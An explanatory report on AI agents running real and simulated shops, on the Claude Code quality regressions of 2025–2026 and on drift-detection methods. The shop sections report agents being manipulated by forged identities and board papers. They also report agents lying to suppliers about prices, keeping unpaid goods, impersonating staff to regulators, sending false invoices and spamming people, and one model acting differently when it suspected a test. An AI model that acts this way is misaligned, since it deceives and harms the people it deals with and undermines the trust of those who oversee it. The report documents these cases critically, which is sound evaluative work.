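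Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) provides some evidence that a newer model wasn't enough. It covers seven vending machines at AI and related companies, with over 500 users and more than $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from Andon Labs' staff. One of them ran on Claude Sonnet 4, the model that began Project Vend's second phase. During a "happy hour" it sold everything for $1, including special orders, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It estimated that it had taken $40 for goods that would cost about $493,000. After someone questioned whether this was viable, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

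The opposite comparison, Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools and checks, is missing. Anthropic's first report says better tools had already made the agent more reliable, but gives no figures.

A full test would run the old and new models both with and without the new procedures. A cheaper test would use a single shop and decide at random, for each new product, whether the agent had to research the price before quoting it. Staff would later compare each quote with the real cost. Both groups would have the same model and customers, so any difference in the quotes would have to come from the research or from chance.

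### Customers who bargain and mislead

A single shop is most useful for finding failures that nobody had thought to test for. In the second phase, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. One case shows that an agent can agree to something illegal, but not how often agents would do so.

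It would also be hard to estimate a rate from these offices. According to Andon Labs, most of its machines faced several attempts a day to trick the agent, far more than an ordinary shop should expect. But staff undid the agents' worst decisions, so the shops' finances look better than they would have if those decisions had stood.

Sometimes a better model would not have helped much. At one company, somebody created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The harness gave the agent only each user's name, so it had no direct way to tell the two people apart, although the price might have been a warning sign. No one received a MacBook, because a person still had to approve each purchase. Andon Labs plans to keep requiring human approval for high-stakes actions.

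In other cases the agent had enough information and still gave in. During a vote on a name for the manager, one employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted it. The employee then changed the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague, and the agent announced that the real Mihir was now chief executive. The organisers had to reverse the appointment. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them behave in business like a friend who wants to be nice. Andon Labs found that agents gave discounts even when their instructions forbade it, but that reminding them of the profit goal helped them stick to it.

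Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the set-ups from both phases as the tricks in its own office became less frequent. One reporter produced forged board papers that suspended the manager's authority and stopped sales for profit. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the journalists talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The business had started with $1,000, according to Futurism. Few customers would forge board papers, but a shop open to the public can't keep out those who would.

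### The simulated shop

Project Vend grew out of *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which language models ran a vending machine. Results varied widely from run to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong. An agent might misread a delivery schedule, forget an order, or fall into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with when the model's context window filled up, so a larger memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them. The blue blazer episode came a few weeks after the paper.

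Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, gives the agent $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as possible. The agent finds suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a location fee of $2 a day. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over several runs, so unsold stock doesn't count. Andon Labs drew on its real machines to add dishonest suppliers, late deliveries, suppliers that go out of business, and customers who demand refunds.

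GPT-6 Astra had the highest result published by September 2026, at $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which earned less than the older Opus 5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best agent's result.

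The balance leaves out the cost of the model, which is $810 per simulated year for Astra and $104 for Sol. Subtracting these costs cuts Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381, well below the margin of $1,074 that Andon Labs gives for Astra's average.

Agents in the simulation bargain much harder than Claudius did. Opus 5.5 took about a fifth off its previous supplier's prices and told a new supplier that it had been charged the lower amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and got that price. It also refused customers refunds, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Part of the reason may be that the agents are told that only their final balance counts. The models are also much newer than those in Project Vend, so the difference can't be attributed to the simulation alone. Whatever the cause, a real shop that treated people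 this way could lose suppliers or end up in court, and a bank balance after one year may not include those costs.

The simulation also leaves out a lot of what made the office shop difficult. It has no staff to manage, no shoplifters and no colleagues trying to get free items such as tungsten cubes. Its suppliers are programs that reply to emails.

An agent can also recognise that it is in a simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, soon after setting the record on Epoch's capabilities index. It recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it suspected a test. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Suspicion may have made it cautious, but Fable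 5.1 had earned only $5,422, so the low score could also reflect a weakness that the two models share.

### Real shops and real money in 2026

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which is based on Claude models. Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). After 13 days, *On Running a Real Business*, a page written in Luna's voice, reported growing revenue, but also suppliers who had stopped replying and tools that didn't work. By September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to a local journalist's account of a visit, summarised in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

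The shop's main aim may not be profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it except to market Andon Labs. Publicity could make the shop worth running at a loss, and could also bring in customers that an ordinary boutique with the same stock would never get.

Luna's memory has been a problem too. In August it decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna had forgotten its own written attendance policy and didn't apply it until reminded. People reviewed and carried out the dismissal, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

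Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, run by an agent called Mona on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* puts sales in the first two weeks at 44,000 kronor, or about $4,660. But sales are a poor guide to how the business was doing. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that they had passed $5,700 by early May, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs when the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode.

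More seriously, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Similar dishonesty had already appeared in the simulation, and it appeared in another trial too. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents were each given $300 and a computer and told to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Running the models cost around $2,800, nearly eight times the $360 that the agents spent on their businesses.

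In December, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a real-money test with stricter rules. Each of three models started five online businesses of its own design, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. The models couldn't send unsolicited messages and had to deliver within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money.

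| Model | Sales, all five businesses | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

Astra won the real test by spending little. It sold nothing, while Fable made 11 of the 12 sales. The result therefore only appears to agree with the simulation, where an earlier Astra leads and Fable 5.2 is well behind. An agent that left its money in the bank would have beaten all three, much as an agent that does nothing can pass some of τ-bench's refund tasks.

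Most new businesses would probably lose money in their first three days, since they have to pay for advertising before anyone buys. A longer trial would show whether Fable's customers come back or its costs mount up. Giving a few people the same $1,000 and rules would also help, because nobody knows yet how much a human beginner would have lost by the 77th hour.

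## The Claude Code regressions of March and April 2026

When a coding agent works on other people's projects, its maker learns of mistakes mostly from user complaints. In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become careless and forgetful. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by the company's response. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The model's weights hadn't changed, and customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API weren't affected.

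### Three changes to the harness

| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The lower effort setting and the deletion bug were in force together for 12 days. The length limit came after Anthropic had fixed both.

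Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so it made medium the default and explained the change in a message in the product. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and after more complaints the company restored high as the default. Its tests had detected the loss in capability, but it had misjudged how much users would mind. A small average loss can also hide a large one on the hardest tasks, but Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown.

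The length limit was an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. It was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. Anthropic says the model's wordiness also makes it smarter on hard problems, so the limit may have cut useful reasoning as well as unnecessary text.

### How the agent forgot its reasons

At each turn, Claude Code normally sends the model the conversation so far, including the reasoning behind earlier edits and tool calls. Anthropic keeps a processed copy of this text in a *cache* so that the model doesn't have to process it again each time, but removes the copy after a period without activity. If the user comes back later, the model has to process the whole history again, which uses up some of the user's limited allowance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* gives an extreme example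 of a session with 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words), where a single message after an hour's break could use up a significant share of the allowance.

Anthropic's engineers tried to reduce this cost by leaving the old reasoning out of the first request after a break of more than an hour. Claude Code was then supposed to send the full reasoning again. What happened instead was this:

1. The user came back after an hour, and Claude Code turned on an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning.
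2. The instruction stayed on for the rest of the session, so every new turn deleted more of the reasoning.
3. If the user sent a message while the agent was in the middle of using a tool, that started a new turn, and the agent lost the reasoning behind the work it was doing at that moment.
4. Each deletion changed the text, so it no longer matched the cache. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

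Suppose the agent has read three files and worked out that it mustn't rename a field because a payment program also uses it. A few turns later, it can see that it read the files and left the field alone, but not why. It might read the files again or rename the field. This fits the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that users reported.

Anthropic calls these resumed sessions a corner case, but they were normal for some people. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) counted 11 sessions that he had left open for an hour or more. He estimated that he typed more prompts into such sessions than into new ones.

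### Why the checks missed the faults

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole product, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that starts a session, gives it a task and checks the result would never trigger the bug, because the session has no hour-long break. Many staff were also using a separate version of Claude Code for testing new features. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning kept the bug from appearing in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

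Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to its AI code reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 didn't. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which changes were faulty. The company doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on harmless changes, and engineers soon stop reading a reviewer's comments if too many are false alarms.

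Several weeks of testing found no problems with the length limit. During the April investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time to see the effect of each, a method called *ablation*. One evaluation showed that the length limit had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when the drop appears in two models. Removing a line from a prompt is easy, so Anthropic had good reason to act without waiting for more evidence.

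The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. LeadDev quotes an engineering executive who noted that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change.

Anthropic says that users ultimately made it possible to find and fix the problems by sending reports through Claude Code's feedback command or posting specific examples that engineers could reproduce. In a discussion on the forum Hacker News, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team asked a user who had complained of rushed work for a report number so that the team could look at the session. Another user replied with five. Engineers can compare the sessions behind such reports to find what they have in common, such as a long break in the session.

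### How many tasks a regression test needs

Even a test of the right kind can be too small. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks were in the evaluation that showed the 3% drop, or what the score was before the drop. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 77%, and a team tests the old version on one batch of tasks and the new version on another.

The team has to accept two kinds of error. At the usual 5% *significance level*, it will raise a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed. If it also wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall, called 80% *power*, the number of tasks in each batch is approximately:

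n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the old and new success rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For a fall from 0.80 to 0.77, the formula gives about 2,900 tasks in each batch. The difference is squared in the denominator, so a fall half as large needs about four times as many tasks. With 50 tasks in each batch, the success rate would have to fall from 80% to about 55% for the team to have the same chance of noticing.

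Giving both versions the same tasks makes the test more sensitive. Much of the variation between batches comes from some tasks being harder than others, and in a paired comparison that part cancels out. Only tasks on which the versions get different results affect the comparison. If *D* is the share of such tasks and *d* is the fall in the success rate:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / d²

Suppose that the old version passes and the new one fails on 6.5% of all tasks, and that the reverse happens on 3.5%. The pass rate still falls by 3 points, but about 870 tasks are now enough to detect the drop. The reduction in tasks is smaller if the agent is inconsistent. In METR's repeated runs, 17% of tasks had mixed results. If the two versions disagreed that often, the team would need about 1,500 tasks.

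The team can also pool results over several days. At 50 tasks a day, collecting 2,900 results for the new version would take about two months, and the team would need as many for the old one. Pooling works for a lasting fault but can hide a short one. The length limit was in force for four days, so even if it lowered the score by 3 points on each day, it would have lowered a 28-day average by only 0.4 points.

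### The serving faults of 2025

Claude users had also experienced regressions in the summer of 2025, but those came from faults in the system that runs the models. In its first notice, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic said that a botched update had degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours in late August. Anthropic's fuller account in September, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, described three separate faults.

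One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first, this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic shared work between servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users could have problems throughout a session while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

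A second fault, from 25 August, occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. A model gives each possible next word a probability and picks from the most likely ones. The third fault was in the fast, approximate method Anthropic used to find those words, which under some conditions returned completely wrong ones. A workaround written in December 2024 for a different problem had hidden the fault. In August, engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the original problem, and this exposed the fault. Whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

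Ordinary benchmarks were unlikely to detect the routing error in its early weeks. Suppose each task is a single request, the normal success rate is 80%, and every misrouted request fails. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls to about 79.4%, and detecting that drop would take around 62,000 tasks in each batch. Testing each group of servers separately is far more efficient because good results from other servers don't dilute the bad ones.

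Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It added that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a fault that causes more mistakes may not show up in the share of tasks completed. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly when users hadn't reported them. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

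Those measures targeted the serving system, but the faults seven months later were in Claude Code. Continuous tests of the models would not have detected them in April 2026, because the models were working properly. In both accounts, Anthropic said the early complaints had been hard to tell from normal variation.

### What independent trackers could see

The 2025 faults led an outside group, MarginLab, to start a public tracker, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. The tracker runs the latest Claude Code on 50 SWE-Bench Pro tasks every day. To be statistically significant, a change must reach 13.8 points for one day's results, 4.8 points for a week's (350 results) and 2.3 points for four weeks' (1,400 results), according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*.

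If the true fall is exactly as large as the threshold, the tracker will miss it about half the time, because the measured fall will be smaller than the threshold. For an 80% chance of detection, the true fall has to be about 1.4 times the threshold, which is 20 points in a day, 7 in a week or 3.3 in four weeks.

In early April the tracker's status was still "Nominal", according to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary on the complaints. The lower effort setting had been in force for a month by then. If the tracker used the default setting, medium effort probably didn't hurt performance much on its tasks, which is consistent with Anthropic's own tests. A benchmark task normally runs from start to finish without the hour's break that triggered the deletion bug, so the tracker could have run many tasks without triggering it. The "Nominal" status was therefore poor evidence that users were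 imagining the problems.

The tracker may have done better in January. In a Hacker News discussion of its results, a member of the Claude Code team confirmed that a harness fault had appeared on 26 January and that Anthropic had reverted the change on the 28th. But at 50 tasks a day, the tracker could have produced only 100 to 150 results over those days, so an apparent fall might have been chance. A SWE-bench co-author recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. In another thread, the tracker's maker put the cost of 50 daily tasks at $100 to $150 at API prices. At that rate, the recommended scheme would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

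A second tracker shows why the choice of baseline matters. Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, reports a pass rate of about 54% with Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7, followed by a dip to 52%. He suggests that the dip came from model compression, routing or server load, but the pass rate alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart or to rule out a change in the harness. Brown also sells a service for switching between models, so he benefits if people worry about drift. His baseline for each model is the median of its first 14 days, and for Opus 4.7 those days presumably include the four with the length limit. The new model's 11-point improvement would have hidden any harm from the limit.

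Claude Code asks users to rate their sessions, but only Anthropic sees the totals. Code Canary, the tracker Benenson (2026) built and describes in *Introducing*, collects developers' ratings separately and publishes them. Its ratings could cover long, interrupted sessions that benchmarks leave out, although people who have just read that Claude Code is getting worse may be more likely to give it a bad rating.

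### An analysis of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed evidence from a user was *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), an analysis of 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls from Claude Code's records on the user's own computer. Press reports attribute the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. Claude itself produced the analysis.

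Between 30 January and 12 February, the agent read 6.6 files for every edit it made. From 8 to 23 March, it read 2.0. The share of edits to files that it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The user's interruptions rose from 0.9 per thousand tool calls in the early period to 11.4 in late March. These measures describe how the agent worked, so they could have shown a decline that a pass rate missed.

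benvanik blamed a change that hid the model's reasoning from the session records, and said that its release matched the decline precisely. The figures in the analysis don't support this. Anthropic began hiding the reasoning on 5 March, but the number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February. By the analysis's own estimate, the model's reasoning was two-thirds shorter by late February. bcherny replied that the change affected only what users could see, not how much the model thought.

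The three changes that Anthropic admitted to don't explain most of the decline either. Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March and introduced the deletion bug on 26 March, after most of the decline had happened. The lower default also shouldn't have affected this user, who had reportedly been running at maximum effort for some time. The timing doesn't fit InfoQ's claim that the symptoms in the analysis align closely with Anthropic's three causes, though they do sound alike.

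When Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in February, it also turned on *adaptive thinking*, which lets the model set how long it thinks on each turn. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, Cherny later conceded that the model had sometimes been given no reasoning on a turn. Anthropic's April account doesn't mention this. Adaptive thinking is a plausible cause of the February decline, but so is the new model, which may have worked differently.

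The user's work had also changed. In February they ran one to three sessions at a time, and in March they ran five to ten or more, across ten projects. Different projects may need different amounts of reading, and a person watching ten agents may interrupt them for different reasons than someone watching a few. A Hacker News commenter made this objection to log-based tools in general, saying that if every task is new, the results can't show which change to Claude Code made things better or worse.

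The user wrote a program to catch phrases such as "good stopping point" and make the agent continue. The analysis reports that it caught 173 of them in the 17 days after 8 March and none before. The user wrote the program in response to this behaviour and added each phrase after an incident, so the earlier zero may only mean that the program wasn't running yet.

A better test would save the starting state of perhaps a few hundred real tasks and rerun them after each update. Changes in the user's work would then not affect the comparison, and each task's results could be compared before and after the update. The records are still useful for deciding what to test, and here they pointed to a possible fault in February that neither the tracker nor Anthropic's explanation covered.

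*The Claude Code Nerf* offers an economic explanation for the regressions. The user's requests in March would have cost an estimated $42,121 at ordinary prices, compared with a $400 subscription, so the provider has a reason to make its agent think less. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. Both can be true, because Anthropic chose to lower the effort setting without changing the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* also connects such decisions to a shortage of computing power. But a motive to cut costs doesn't show that a particular decline was deliberate, and the deletion bug probably raised costs by making Anthropic process the same text again.

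### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI had similar trouble with its coding agent, Codex. In autumn 2025 it assigned a team to investigate complaints. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team found several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using it. Accuracy fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more. A bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions made the model switch languages mid-answer.

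The team had moved all of OpenAI's staff to the same set-up as outside users months before Anthropic promised a similar step. They also improved the feedback command so that users could label a report as a bug, a good result or a bad result and add a description, and engineers could trace each report to the exact hardware that had handled the conversation. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

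They still missed a fault that Fitch describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. A security measure in the public version, first released on 1 October 2025, removed settings that some programs use to find fast mathematical software. As a result, programs that Codex started used slower software without showing an error. In Fitch's test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. The settings were removed before Codex's monitoring started, so the monitoring couldn't record the removal. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026 with a test that reproduced it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the release. This account is Fitch's own, but OpenAI's release notes thank him for the investigation.

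A later regression, in Codex, was much shorter. On 15 May 2026, the head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, acknowledged that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 perform worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours. The next day he said the fix was complete, according to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*.

### Releasing changes in stages

After the April investigation, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, to keep testing the effect of each line, and to limit instructions written for one model to that model. Any change that might make the agent less capable would be rolled out gradually, with a *soak period* in which engineers leave the change running for a while before extending it.

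According to Anthropic's 2025 account, its teams already released changes to small groups first, but the serving faults still got through. A small release helps only if somebody measures the right thing in it. Assigning users to the old or new version at random would be a good start, because harder projects, busy servers and alarming news stories would then affect both groups about equally. Anthropic introduced the length limit on the same day as Opus 4.7, and could have separated their effects by giving the limit to a random half of the new model's users.

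Comparing only the sessions that a change affects can greatly reduce the sample needed. Suppose a tenth of sessions include a long break, and the deletion bug cuts their success rate from 80% to 50%. The rate across all sessions falls by 3 points, so Anthropic would need about 2,900 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If it compared only sessions with a long break, it would need about 40 in each group, which it would find among roughly 400 sessions per group. The engineers who wrote the change knew that it applied only after an hour's break, so they could have chosen this comparison in advance.

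Real sessions don't come with a correct answer, so Anthropic would need an indirect measure of success, such as users' ratings, interruptions, or how often the agent rereads the same file. To catch this bug, the soak period would also have had to last at least an hour, because no session would have been idle long enough to trigger it before then.

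## Proposed measures of drift in agents

Anthropic took weeks to confirm that the complaints about Claude Code reflected real faults. An automatic alarm that compares an agent's recent work with its earlier work could be faster. Engineers have long used such alarms on factory lines and prediction models, and researchers are now adapting them to agents or proposing new ones.

### Alarms from older machine learning

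Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), proposed the *Drift Detection Method*, or DDM, which watches a model's error rate. If a share *p* of the first *i* predictions were wrong, the standard error is:

s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

DDM stores the values of *p* and *s* from when *p* + *s* was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when *p* + *s* reaches p_min + 2 × s_min, and an alarm at p_min + 3 × s_min.

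Suppose a refund agent's lowest error rate is 10%, reached after 400 runs. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, so DDM gives a warning when p + s reaches 13% and an alarm when it reaches 14.5%. If the agent then starts getting 20% of refunds wrong, the overall error rate climbs slowly because it still includes the first 400 runs. On average, the warning comes after about 73 more runs and the alarm after about 180. DDM reacts more slowly after a long good record. With 4,000 earlier runs, the alarm would take about 420 more.

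*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, dates from 1954 and avoids this problem by keeping a running total that can't fall below zero. Let *x* be 1 for a wrong refund and 0 for a right one. After each run:

new total = max(0, old total + x − δ)

The alarm sounds when the total passes a chosen threshold. With δ at 0.15, the total keeps dropping back to zero while the error rate is 10%. At 20%, it rises by an average of 0.05 per run, so it would pass a threshold of 5 after about 100 runs. According to a survey by Gama et al. (2013), a lower δ detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms.

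*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced *ADWIN*, which keeps a window of recent results and compares its older part with its newer part. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN drops the older part. Users don't have to guess in advance how quickly the results will change, and the method has proven limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes.

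These methods can work well on prediction tasks. Gama and colleagues tested DDM on electricity prices in New South Wales, where a model had to predict whether the price would be above or below its recent average. When DDM set how much recent data the model learned from, the model got 10.4% of the final day's predictions wrong, compared with 18.7% when it learned from all the data. Each prediction could be checked soon after it was made, once the price for that half-hour was known.

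A refund agent rarely gets quick and reliable feedback. A customer who gets too much money won't complain, and one who gets too little may take weeks to dispute the amount. The shop could pay staff to check every refund, but then it would save little by using an agent.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent gets 5% of kettle orders wrong and 30% of furniture orders. If furniture grows from 20% of requests to 40%, the overall error rate rises from 10% to 15% and DDM eventually raises an alarm, although the agent has not got worse at either task. The error rate can also fall without any improvement in the agent if users learn what it does badly and stop asking for it.

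The shop also can't tell from an alarm how to respond. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that researchers working on these detectors study whether a change occurred and mostly assume the response is retraining. Retraining would have been the wrong response to the Claude Code regressions, because the faults were in the harness.

### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a measure that combines twelve signs of change in systems of several cooperating agents. Each sign has a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable.

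| Group | Weight | What its three components measure |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Whether similar requests get similar answers, whether the reasoning follows similar steps, and whether the agent's confidence matches its accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agent calls, in what order, and with what settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | How often agents agree, how many messages a handover takes, and whether each agent keeps to its role |
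| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | How much the length of answers varies, whether new kinds of error appear, and how often a person has to step in |

The *Agent Stability Index* (ASI) averages the three components in each group and then combines the groups:

ASI = 0.30 × responses + 0.25 × tools + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × boundaries

The first 20 interactions provide the baseline. The system then calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm if the index is below 0.75 in three windows in a row.

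Rath reports that drifted systems succeeded on 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and needed human help 0.98 times per task instead of 0.31. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Adding examples of the agent's early work to its prompt reduced drift by 70.4%, and combining this with two other remedies reduced it by 81.5%.

All of these figures come from a simulation of 847 workflows, in which Rath used modelled versions of GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models. The simulation also supplied the correct answers, so the figures depend on what Rath assumed about how agents drift. The paper reports that the main differences are statistically significant, but this shows only that the simulated groups differ. Rath writes that the fall in success "validates agent drift as a critical reliability concern", which a simulation can't do. Part of the result is also circular.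 The rate of human intervention is one of the index's twelve components, so systems with a low index will tend to need more human help partly because needing help lowers the index.

Whatever the simulation shows, the formula gives human intervention too little weight, only 0.20/3, or about 0.067. If staff began overruling every decision and nothing else changed, the index could fall only from 1 to about 0.93. Even if all three boundary components fell to zero, it would be 0.80, still above the alarm level. In practice several components would probably fall together, but a shop whose staff are overruling every refund shouldn't have to wait for that to get an alarm.

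An agent can also be stable but wrong, for example if it always counts the refund period from the wrong date. And if the shop cuts that period from 30 days to 14, an agent that correctly follows the new rule will lose points because its answers to the same requests change. The components of the score are probably more useful separately, as clues about what to inspect, like the falling number of files read per edit in benvanik's analysis of Claude Code.

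In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) propose measures that need neither correct answers nor a record of healthy behaviour. One estimates how much a message helps to predict the reply when the previous message is already known. When they replaced messages with others from the same conversation, this measure fell by 87–92%, so it responds to whether messages fit together. But all 58 of their conversations between a person and a model came from one author, and for many of them the measure was inconclusive. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested an alarm threshold, a false-alarm rate or a detection delay.

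Other designs are closer to working monitors, though their tests are narrow. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to agents' runs and tests it on four kinds of deliberately introduced failure. It also checks that every figure an agent states can be traced to a tool result, which would catch a refund agent that promised $40 when no tool had returned that amount. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) lets users label each alert as right or wrong, and tests any resulting change to the monitor on a set of prompts before adopting it. However, its alert thresholds come from only 100 synthetic prompts.

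### Whether long conversations keep getting worse

Drift can also happen within a single session. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that it levelled off rather than growing steadily as the conversation got longer. At each turn, they measured the *divergence* between the probabilities that a small open model and GPT-4.1 assigned to the next words. Divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. It fluctuated around a roughly constant level in a rewriting task with conflicting instructions and in simulated shop and airline conversations.

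To estimate that level, they related the change in divergence from one turn to the next to its current value, *D*:

change in D = a + b × D

If *b* is negative, high values of *D* tend to fall and low values tend to rise, and the expected change is zero at *D* = −*a*/*b*. For the smaller Llama model, this level was 20.4. The level fell to 17.6 when the researchers reminded the model of its goal twice during the conversation.

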